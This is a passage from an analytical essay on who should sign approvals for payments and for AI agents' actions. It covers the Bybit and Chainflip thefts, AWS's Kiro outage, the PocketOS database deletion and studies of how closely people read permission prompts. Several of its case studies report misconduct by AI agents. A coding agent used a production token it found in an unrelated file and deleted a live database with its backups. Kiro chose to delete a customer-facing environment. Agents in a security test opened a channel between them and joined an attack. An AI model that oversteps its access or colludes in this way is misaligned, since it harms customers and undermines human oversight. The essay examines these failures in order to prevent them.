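Agents often have no comparable history. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, argues that a developer can create, change and delete an agent inside an application without involving the people who manage identities. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* covers a webinar by the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity. Kantara's working group warned of credentials that outlive their agents, and of "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its level of trust stays the same. A firm that swaps the model behind its invoice agent without reviewing the agent's limits has this second problem. Desai has products to sell, and neither source includes figures on how often these problems occur.

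NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo from August 2026, recommends that users never share their credentials with agents. Each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. Access should be narrow and brief, and a credential should work only for the system it was issued for. Fisher and Galluzzo think firms can do much of this with existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give an application limited access without revealing a password. This is harder for consumer services, because a shop or bank doesn't control its customers' agents and may be unable to distinguish a customer from an agent that has the customer's password.

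The August post also warns of approval fatigue and compares it with a known attack in which criminals send login requests until the victim accepts one.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), a second post, followed on 27 October. Under its ten tenets, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an accountable identity that others can trace to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. What an agent is allowed to do should remain separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and it plans a practice guide with worked implementations.

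An agent with its own identity can submit proposals in its own name, so the executor can enforce the rule that no initiator may approve its own proposal.

### Who should hold the power

The user who gave the agent its task usually knows best what they wanted. If the agent is buying shoes with the user's money, there is hardly anyone else who could approve the purchase. The case for letting the user sign is weaker at work, because the user may be the person whose spending the firm wants to control. An employee who tells an agent to order a laptop and then signs the order has approved their own purchase. The user's signature also proves little if the agent runs under the user's account and can reach the key, because the agent could have signed. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes the log that such account sharing produces, which shows that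 an employee's account opened a system but not whether the employee or an agent did it.

A named employee such as Rahman can be independent of the request and answer for the decision afterwards. The firm can check her identity properly and give her a device that the agent can't use. But she goes on holiday and can become a bottleneck. If she has 40 proposals an hour to read and no way to check the bank details, she will also be unfairly blamed for errors she had little chance of noticing.

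When signing authority belongs to a role, any qualified treasury employee can sign if a colleague is absent, and a mandate from "the finance controller" can survive a change of controller. Firms sometimes give the role one shared key, which is a mistake because nobody can then tell which member signed. It is better for the policy to name the role and for each member to sign with a personal key. The person who assigns employees to the role also needs supervision, because everyone they add can sign.

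The system's operator is always available and can apply a policy to thousands of payments, so it is a reasonable signer for low-value transactions under rules that someone else has signed. If it also signed for large ones, a single party would receive the request, choose what evidence to show, approve the payment and execute it. Schrock bars the operator from holding approvers' keys for this reason. In ChainIT's design, the control service issues the last credential before payment, so even there the operator has considerable power. The operator's signature should mean that the required checks passed, and the firm should not count it as a human approval.

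Another AI agent becomes the most tempting choice of signer as the number of proposals grows. It can check every digit of every account number against the supplier file at any hour, and it won't approve a payment out of boredom. How much protection it adds depends on how independent its mistakes are from those of the other reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss one altered account in 20. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in 400. If they are copies of the same model and the same planted text misleads both, they may still both miss one in 20 and sign the bad payments.

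Agents meant to work separately may not stay separate. According to Biometric Update, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up a communication channel, and around 700 took part in the attack. They were in a cybersecurity test and had no role in approving payments, so we can't tell from the incident how often a reviewing agent would collude. It is still a good reason not to assume that two agents are independent just because they run in separate processes.

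Blackburn and colleagues treat an agent as a recipient of authority, never as its source. On that view, a reviewing agent can sign within a grant from a person who could have approved the payment, and that person remains responsible. For now, the safest use of a reviewing agent is to block a payment or refer it to a human. The firm should still require named people, qualified by role, to sign large or irreversible payments with their own keys.

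### A law that requires two people

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act is unusual in specifying who must confirm an AI system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers made an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are some of the most likely uses.

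The rule was not written for agents that propose payments, and it is less strict than a signed quorum. The Act's recitals allow the person operating the system to be one of the two people, and suggest that automatic log entries may be enough to record the checks. Racioppi's "confirm" setting would still not satisfy the rule on its own, because it requires human confirmation but not a second person.

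Article 14(5) does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, delayed it. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The earlier date covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, so the two-person rule applies from 2 December 2027.

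## The Bybit theft and what signers could see

A rule that calls for two or three signers assumes that each of them can notice a mistake the others missed. On 21 February 2025, three people at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, signed what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets, and thieves took about $1.4 billion. No AI agent took part. The theft was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when another exchange, Binance, lost about $6.34 billion, according to The Block's *Binance*. Bybit's signers were authorized and used their own keys, but they couldn't easily read what they were signing.

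### How the page changed the proposal

Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, whose keys stay on devices disconnected from the internet, and staff topped up an online wallet from it when needed. The cold wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) and pays out only as its code allows. This contract, a product called Safe{Wallet} (Safe), was therefore the executor, and it required at least three signatures. One employee would propose and sign a transfer on Safe's web page, and the others would open the same page, see the pending transfer and add their signatures.

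The attackers put extra code into that page. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), written for the security firm NCC Group, goes through the altered code line by line. The code did not affect Safe's other customers. When someone at Bybit was about to sign a transfer from the cold wallet, the code saved a copy of the real proposal, replaced it with a different one and sent that to the signer's device. After the device signed, the code put the original proposal back beside the new signature, so the next signer saw the transfer Bybit had intended.

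| Field | Bybit's usual transfer | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's online wallet | A contract belonging to the attackers |
| Ether to send | The sum Bybit wanted to move | 0 |
| Data | None | An instruction named "transfer", with an attacker's address |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegatecall |

Safe's server should have rejected the restored proposal because the signature submitted with it was for something else. Rivas and colleagues infer that the server accepted the mismatch, and they confirmed that the current version rejects such mismatches. The check would have made the theft harder but probably wouldn't have prevented it, since attackers who controlled the page could also have changed what it displayed to the later signers.

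### What the devices could show

Each signer still had a second screen, on a hardware wallet. This device is like Nadia Rahman's security key with a small display, which shows some information about a message before the device signs it. The attackers had not tampered with the wallets, so the information they displayed was true, but it was hard to read.

Some hardware wallets support EIP-712, an Ethereum standard that sets out a message in labelled fields. On such a device, a signer would have seen a long destination address, a block of 136 hexadecimal characters under "data", and a 1 under "operation" instead of the usual 0. The standard has no way to show what the instruction in the data field will do. A device without EIP-712 support shows even less, so its owner has to sign blind.

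The 1, which marked the transaction as a delegatecall, was the best clue. But Bybit had legitimately used a delegatecall on 14 January to move another kind of cryptocurrency, so a signer who noticed the digit might well have remembered that and carried on. Rivas and colleagues think blind signing is so likely in practice that designers should plan for it.

### Why every signature was valid

An ordinary call runs another contract's code on that contract's own records. A delegatecall runs the other contract's code on the caller's records instead, so that code can rewrite them.

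Bybit's wallet depended on delegatecalls even on a normal day, because it consisted of two contracts. A small one, the proxy, held the money. In the first position of its storage, slot 0, it kept the address of a second contract that contained Safe's rules about signatures, and it ran those rules by delegatecall whenever somebody used the wallet. Whoever could change slot 0 could therefore change the rules. The theft went like this:

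1. The attackers themselves submitted the substitute transaction with the three signatures. The wallet accepted signed transactions from anybody.
2. The proxy looked up slot 0 and ran Safe's rules.
3. Safe's rules checked the signatures against the fields they had received. All three matched, because these were the fields that the signers' devices had signed.
4. The signed operation was a delegatecall, so the wallet ran the attackers' "transfer" instruction on its own records. The instruction moved no money. It wrote the address of another of the attackers' contracts into slot 0.
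5. From then on, the proxy ran the attackers' code. That code let them empty the wallet without any further signature from Bybit.

The executor had computed the hash for itself, as it should, but the attackers had changed the proposal before anyone signed it.

### Three signers and one screen

The quorum still protected Bybit against the theft of a single key. It gave much less protection against a false page, because signers misled by the same page would probably make the same mistake. Two copies of one model add little as reviewers for the same reason.

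Suppose each of three signers misses 10 per cent of frauds. If they check independently, all three will miss the same fraud only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they all rely on one screen, that figure can be as high as 10 per cent, the same as with a single signer.

Most real groups of signers will be somewhere in between, but they can still miss nearly as many frauds as a single signer. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 frauds arrive through a false page that none of the signers can see past, and that each signer also misses 20 of the other 920 at random. Each signer then misses 100 frauds, or 10 per cent. Together they miss all of the 80 and almost none of the rest, or about 8 per cent. That figure would be about the same with seven signers.

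Even this overstates the protection a quorum gives, because the 10 per cent is an average and thieves don't choose their method at random. An attacker who can alter the shared page will send the kind of fraud that every signer misses.

Adding an automated check to human review doesn't help if the check doesn't cover the place where the deception happens. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that Bybit already had an AI-based system for inspecting suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told the magazine that such systems look for odd patterns in transactions, and that a transaction obtained by deception can appear normal. The deception happened on a web page before anything reached the blockchain, and the system probably did not monitor that page.

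### Bybit or Safe

Bybit's forensic investigation traced the altered code to a Safe developer's computer. According to that finding, Safe supplied a dangerous page to a customer who had good reason to trust it. Safe's server also seems to have accepted signatures that did not match their proposals, which would be a separate fault.

Outside analysts put much of the blame on Bybit. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a firm that helped trace the money, told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on their hardware wallets. Rivas and colleagues add that Bybit needed a wallet for simple transfers but chose one that could run almost any instruction. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, by Trail of Bits, a security company that reviews such systems, suggests that the signers probably used general-purpose computers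 and had no second way to check a transaction. Trail of Bits admits that it is extrapolating from outside and may be wrong about Bybit's practices. None of these accounts comes from the signers, and Rivas and colleagues used the code to work out what was on the screens.

The case against Bybit as a company is stronger than the case against three of its employees. Carelessness seems to me the weakest charge, if it means they should have decoded 136 hexadecimal characters by eye. Safe was responsible for the false page, but Bybit decided to make one supplier's page the only readable account of a transaction that could empty a wallet of this size. With that much at stake, the company could have afforded a second, separate way to read the transaction.

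### Four remedies

Trail of Bits recommends that signers run a verification script on a separate, secure workstation. The script decodes the proposal and computes its hash, which the signer compares with the hash on the hardware wallet. This check would have exposed the attack on Bybit whichever version of the transaction Safe's server supplied to the script. The hash of the original transfer would have differed from the one on the wallet, and the substitute would have shown up as a delegatecall to an unknown address.

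A hash of this kind has 64 hexadecimal characters, and people in a hurry compare only the first few and the last few. An attacker who can vary an unimportant field needs about 4.3 billion attempts to match eight chosen characters, which a computer can do easily. Trail of Bits therefore asks signers to compare the full hash, byte by byte. The three signers should also not all depend on one copy of the script on one workstation, because an attacker who compromised it could deceive all three. A display binding has the same weakness if the attacker controls the software that prepares the text.

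Simulation software can run a proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and report the result before anyone signs. Signers can understand this report more easily than decoded instructions because it describes the transaction's effects. But the substitute transaction moved no ether or other currency, so a simulator that listed only balance changes would have shown none. A signer who expected a large transfer might have been alarmed, or might have taken the result for a glitch. To be useful, the simulator would have had to report that the transaction would change the code controlling the wallet, and to run somewhere other than the web page under suspicion.

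**Restricted operations.** If a wallet cannot perform a signed delegatecall, an attacker cannot use one to take control of it, however many people sign. Trail of Bits recommends disabling the operation entirely or making each signature valid only for one named piece of code. Rivas and colleagues say Bybit should have used a simpler contract, with built-in instructions for the few kinds of transfer it needed. Such a contract would also have made the messages on the hardware wallets readable.

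This looks like the best of the four because it doesn't depend on anybody's attention. However, Bybit would have needed another way to make its January transfer, and a wallet with fixed code is harder to repair. An attacker could also still substitute a different payee in an ordinary transfer, so the contract would need a list of permitted destinations as well. That list could have been very short for a wallet used mainly to top up another of Bybit's wallets.

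A contract can hold a signed transaction for hours before executing it, so that staff have time to notice a fraud and cancel it. Trail of Bits also suggests this. An exchange may not want to wait hours for a routine top-up, but it could easily wait a day for a change to the wallet's code. The delay does not help if nobody reads the pending transaction on an independent screen, or if the only people able to cancel it are asleep.

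Rivas and colleagues also propose an internal service that checks each signed transaction against the company's policies before it goes to the blockchain. This would not have stopped the Bybit theft without a change to the contract as well, because the attackers submitted the transaction themselves and would have bypassed the service.

### Chainflip and signatures that nobody requested

All of these remedies except the restrictions on operations and timing assume that a signer looks at something before signing. On 21 November 2026, thieves took about $12.6 million from Chainflip, an exchange that moves funds between blockchains, and no signer had anything to look at. No AI agent took part in the approvals in this case either.

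Chainflip kept its funds in vaults controlled by 150 validators, computers that run the exchange's software and approve its payments automatically. Each validator held a share of the vault's signing key, and any 100 of them could together produce a valid signature. No validator was supposed to have the whole key. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) adds that the validators replaced the key every three days.

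Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the theft transactions carried valid vault signatures that the network had never requested. The day before, the attacker had registered as a new validator with the minimum deposit. The account never joined the active group and had no vote, but existing validators accepted connections from it because candidates must be able to communicate with them. Chainflip's investigators believe that the attacker then exploited a flaw in a networking library, ran code on the validators' machines and copied the key shares. They have not fully confirmed every step, and the report does not give the number of machines affected.

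If that account is right, independence failed in a different way. The 150 validators had separate machines and separate shares, but they ran the same software with the same flaw, so a method that worked on one would work on the next. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* argues that the attacker did not need to compromise many validators, only to extract many shares. I don't find the distinction convincing, because running code on a machine and copying its secrets ordinarily counts as compromising it. The shared flaw made the hundredth validator about as easy to compromise as the first.

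The three-day key rotation didn't help, because the first theft came less than 20 hours after the validators began accepting the attacker's connections. Something similar had already happened at THORChain, where an attacker collected enough leaked key fragments from other validators to rebuild a vault's whole private key.

Each withdrawal from the Ethereum vault carries a serial number to prevent replay. The latest numbers were around 315,000, but the attacker's had 39 digits. According to the data firm Bitquery, whose findings The Block reports, it was the only one of 299,677 signatures since 2023 to break the sequence. A vault that required the next number in order would have refused this transaction, but an attacker with the key could have signed another with the right number, so a break in the sequence is more useful as an alarm than as a way to block theft.

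Chainflip's alarm went off at 06:49, eight minutes after the first theft, in a channel where staff were still testing it and had seen false positives. A team member raised the matter at 07:41. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault in those 52 minutes. A half-hour delay on withdrawals would have run out before anyone looked.

New keys were active by 08:22, but the remaining bitcoin was still at risk because coins at an old Bitcoin address stay under the old key until someone moves them. According to Onchain Diary, the attacker used the stolen key at 11:24 to take another 10.48 bitcoin. In an early report, The Block suggested that this transfer might be Chainflip moving its own money to safety, a reasonable guess because the signature was valid.

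A better screen would not have helped Chainflip. Keeping the shares in hardware that blocks their export would have made them harder to copy, but code running on the same machine might still have used the hardware to sign. Varied software would have helped more, at considerable expense. The Ethereum vault could also have limited how much it paid out per hour, whoever signed, as long as the same key could not raise the limit. But most of the stolen value was in bitcoin, and Bitcoin's simple payment rules make such a limit much harder to build.

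## Two outages in which AI agents used borrowed authority

Unlike the thefts at Bybit and Chainflip, the next two outages involved no attacker. In December 2025 and April 2026, coding agents trying to fix a fault deleted systems that customers were using. The first agent worked with an engineer's permissions, and the second used a token that its owner had created for a different job.

### Kiro at Amazon Web Services

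Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), can change running systems as well as write programs. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account. Amazon replied in a public statement and in comments to reporters.

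| Point | The newspaper's account | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Customers lost a system for 13 hours | A brief interruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Permissions | AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions | An engineer used a role with broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | The engineers needed no second person's approval, which such changes normally require | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and users configure what it may do |
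| Cause | Engineers let an agent act without intervention, with foreseeable results | User error, and a coincidence that AI tools were involved |
| Second outage | Yes, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh report for Reuters that the affected region was one of two in mainland China.

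The two accounts overlap more than the tone of Amazon's reply suggests. In both, someone had broader permissions than they should have had, and Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. The Decoder also reports a milder answer from Amazon about the second outage, that it did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". The two answers could both be true if something went wrong in an internal system, so Amazon's denial may cover only customer-facing services.

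Amazon argues that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same outage. The role did allow that, but Amazon's argument leaves out how the agent came to choose deletion. Engineers often have no reason to use excess permissions, so a misconfigured role can go unnoticed for a long time. An agent that tries every available route to a working system is more likely to find those permissions. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no figures. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) says that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80 per cent weekly use of Kiro, so these tools were not rare among its engineers.

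Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers rely on. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. It also matters whether the peer reviews the access or the change. A colleague could approve an engineer's use of a powerful role for the afternoon, and an agent could then use that role for a deletion the colleague never saw.

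A similar dispute followed in March over Amazon's shopping site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the outages under review involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC reported that an internal document had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting. A second signer would have prevented the wiki mistake only if they knew the page was out of date.

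### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the company's outage to 24 April 2026. An agent running in the code editor Cursor, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, the company's test environment.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X, which Financial Express quotes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single deletion command with the token attached, which within nine seconds erased the production database and the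 backups stored in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action, but this one is consistent with the command, which identified the volume by a string of characters, without a name or environment. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions that prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. Read literally, that rule covered only commands in Git, a tool for managing versions of code. Even a broader rule in a prompt could not have stopped a command from reaching Railway.

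Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab later wrote for Railway that the request was authenticated, and that the programming interface (API) honoured it as it would a request from an ordinary script. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletion through the API was immediate. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread, a Railway employee told that customer that the 48-hour window did not cover the API.

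Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS got back. Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup, and Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the recent months. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab agrees, and adds that the command had made the backups look unavailable. Techzine's account matches the situation before Crane's announcement, and Crane had no obvious reason to exaggerate Railway's success.

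They also disagreed about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token gave full control and that customers could not limit one. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had four levels of access:

- an account token, which reaches everything its owner can reach
- a workspace token, for one team's workspace
- a project token, for one project or one environment within it
- OAuth, for outside applications to which a user grants particular permissions.

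PocketOS had the broadest kind of token. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

Both men are partly right. Railway's first three levels limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted to limit what it could do. This matters because the domains presumably belonged to the production service, so a project token for production might also have reached the production database unless Railway could restrict the token to domains.

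Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that customers can now undo API deletions for 48 hours, and Railway also delays the deletion of backups. On tokens, Abdelwahab promised only to review how the site explains each level of access. Railway's undated *Public API* lists three types of token besides OAuth. Elsewhere in its documentation, Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access, and to use a project token when an integration needs only one project.

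### How access turned into approval

When an agent runs with an engineer's permissions, the engineer counts as both initiator and approver under the rule against self-approval. Kiro's default prompt requires a human to approve the agent's action, but that human is the engineer who asked for the change and wants the fault fixed, so the prompt separates duties only weakly. If the engineer has switched the prompts off, one set of permissions is enough to both propose and authorise the change.

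At PocketOS, the agent's authority came from a token, not from the person it worked for. Railway's API accepted the token from anyone who presented it. In effect, PocketOS approved every later operation on its account when it created the token, though Crane believed the approval covered only web domains. Nobody exercised any judgement after that. Saving the token in a file extended the approval to every program that could read the file.

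A narrower token would have reduced what the agent could destroy. Anyone who found it could still have used it, so the company would also have had to keep it out of the agent's reach. Railway's newer connection for AI tools comes closer to doing both. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool may access, and the tool receives short-lived tokens that it doesn't have to store on disk.

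### What a second signature would have changed

If AWS's systems had required a second engineer's signature to delete a production environment, Kiro would have had to stop, however broad its role. The result would then have depended on what the second engineer was shown. Deleting and recreating an environment is a common way to repair a test system, so a reviewer told only that Kiro planned to do this might well have agreed. If the proposal had also stated that customers were using the environment and how long a rebuild would take, the reviewer would have had a reason to refuse. According to the Financial Times, AWS normally required a second approval for such changes, so it mainly needed to extend that rule to its agents.

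A signature requirement at Railway would have made a bigger difference, because no human saw the deletion before it happened. The token alone would not have been enough, so Crane would have received a request to delete a volume he had never asked anyone to delete. The unexpected request would probably have led him to check it before signing. Even a very small company could manage this, since it takes only one person's signature.

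It would have worked only if the signing key were on a separate device, like the finance controller's, because an agent that finds a token in a file can find a key there too. The request would also have had to identify the volume as production and mention its backups. If the request had repeated the agent's belief that this was a staging volume, Crane might have approved it.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane demands a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His examples are typing the volume's name, a text message, an email or some other approval outside the agent's channel. Typing the name fails his test because an agent can do it, and email fails if the agent can read the inbox.

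Railway chose to delay deletions rather than require a signature for them. The delay would have protected PocketOS's data even if nobody had read the deletion request. But the rental firms would still have lost their bookings system until somebody noticed and restored the volume. For an outage like the one at AWS, where the reported harm was the interruption itself, an undo period helps only if staff can use it quickly.

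### How closely people read approval requests

A second signature helps only if the signer reads the request. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, which shows that they do refuse some requests, although many may simply want a different feature.

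By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic also directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

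Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the humans approved. The humans blocked 6 that it allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, barely more than the classifier alone. The humans caught only about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rate.

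Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and its figures need some caution. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the command, and testers who clicked quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful readers. The testers were also the agent's users, busy with a task. A colleague whose only job is to review the request might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

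The low rate early in a session suggests that asking less often is not enough, and other evidence suggests that the content of the request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four approval screens and asked them to judge six harmless and six harmful requests. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

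| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers who saw more information approved fewer harmful requests, but they took longer and refused a few more harmless ones. It is less certain that organising the facts helped. After adjustment, the last two screens differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than a signer would meet at work, and people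 who expect harmful requests probably check more carefully. Even so, volunteers with the best screen approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

Seeing a failure seems to make reviewers more alert only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an agent through a series of tasks, some with a defect that set off no warning. They caught 38.9 per cent of these silent defects before they had seen an automated check fail, and 40 per cent afterwards. They caught 12 of 24 when the silent defect came in the next task after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed, but a firm that has just had an outage shouldn't count on its reviewers staying alert.

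Reports from ordinary use fit these results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt told them too little. Some had both problems. For instance, a prompt to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The collection includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often review works. Interviewees and survey respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reading requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

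*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* suggests that organisations watch for this decline by tracking whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, and by planting known errors, much like Schrock's drills.

Anthropic uses a classifier to approve actions in Claude Code, which relieves tired users. But after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who by then may be approving requests without reading them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) also criticises commercial agents for offering automated reviewers that users may have little or no control over. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

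Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per request for their best screen. At that rate, 100 requests would take a signer 55 minutes, which supports limiting signatures to rare, high-risk actions, as Schrock does.

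## Microsoft's 2016 signing key and the retirement of keys

A signer's care is wasted if the executor also accepts a key that should have been retired years earlier. Microsoft created a signing key in 2016 that hackers used in May and June 2023 to read the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. No AI agent took part. The hackers didn't need anyone's approval because they used the key to make their own login tokens, which Microsoft's mail service accepted as coming from the account holders.

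The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of federal officials and private security experts, attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

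### The key that Microsoft stopped replacing

Microsoft has one identity system for consumers and another for organisations. When a user logs in, the system signs a token with its private key, and the mail service checks the token with the matching public key. Anyone who obtains the private key can sign a token in any user's name, without needing that user's password.

The consumer system is more than 20 years old, and its engineers replaced signing keys by hand, at long intervals. Microsoft had automated this work in the enterprise system and meant to do the same in the consumer system, but had not by 2023. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation, the company stopped replacing consumer keys. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but postponed this because it had difficulty strengthening the consumer key systems. Staff received no alerts about the age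 of the keys still in use.

Microsoft later called the key "inactive" in a statement quoted in *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese* (Schneier, 2023). The word is misleading because, although Microsoft may have stopped signing with the key, its mail service still accepted signatures made with it, so the hackers could still use it. Feisty Duck, which publishes a cryptography newsletter, notes that the security company Wiz found the key's certificate had expired in 2021. Presumably the software that checked tokens looked up the public key in a list and ignored the certificate's dates.

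The Board concludes that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued rotating keys manually, finished automating rotation, or set up alerts for ageing keys. The first two claims are convincing. The third is weaker because Microsoft had already let this key's retirement date pass, so an alert would have helped only if it reached someone with the authority to have the key retired.

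### How a consumer key opened government mail

A separate fault made the theft far more serious. The 2016 key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail addresses. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both identity systems in one place, for applications that served both kinds of user. Software that relied on this list had to check that one of the listed keys had signed the token and that this key belonged to the right identity system for the account.

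Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how the second check went missing. The company described it in the documentation, but the code library that it gave developers performed only the first. When the mail developers switched to the shared list in 2022, they assumed that the library did both. Write *C* for the set of consumer keys and *E* for the set of enterprise keys. For an enterprise mailbox, the service accepted a token *m* with signature *s* if

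Verify(*k*, *H*(*m*), *s*) succeeded for some *k* in *C* ∪ *E*,

when it should have required *k* to be in *E*. This is the same mistake as paying an invoice because a manager's signature is genuine, without asking whether she may approve that invoice.

This fault let the hackers open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. According to the Board, the intrusion would not have reached the State Department or any other enterprise customer without it.

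### A theft without an explanation

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in mid-June, through an alert that its staff had written to catch unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and realised on 26 June that someone was forging tokens.

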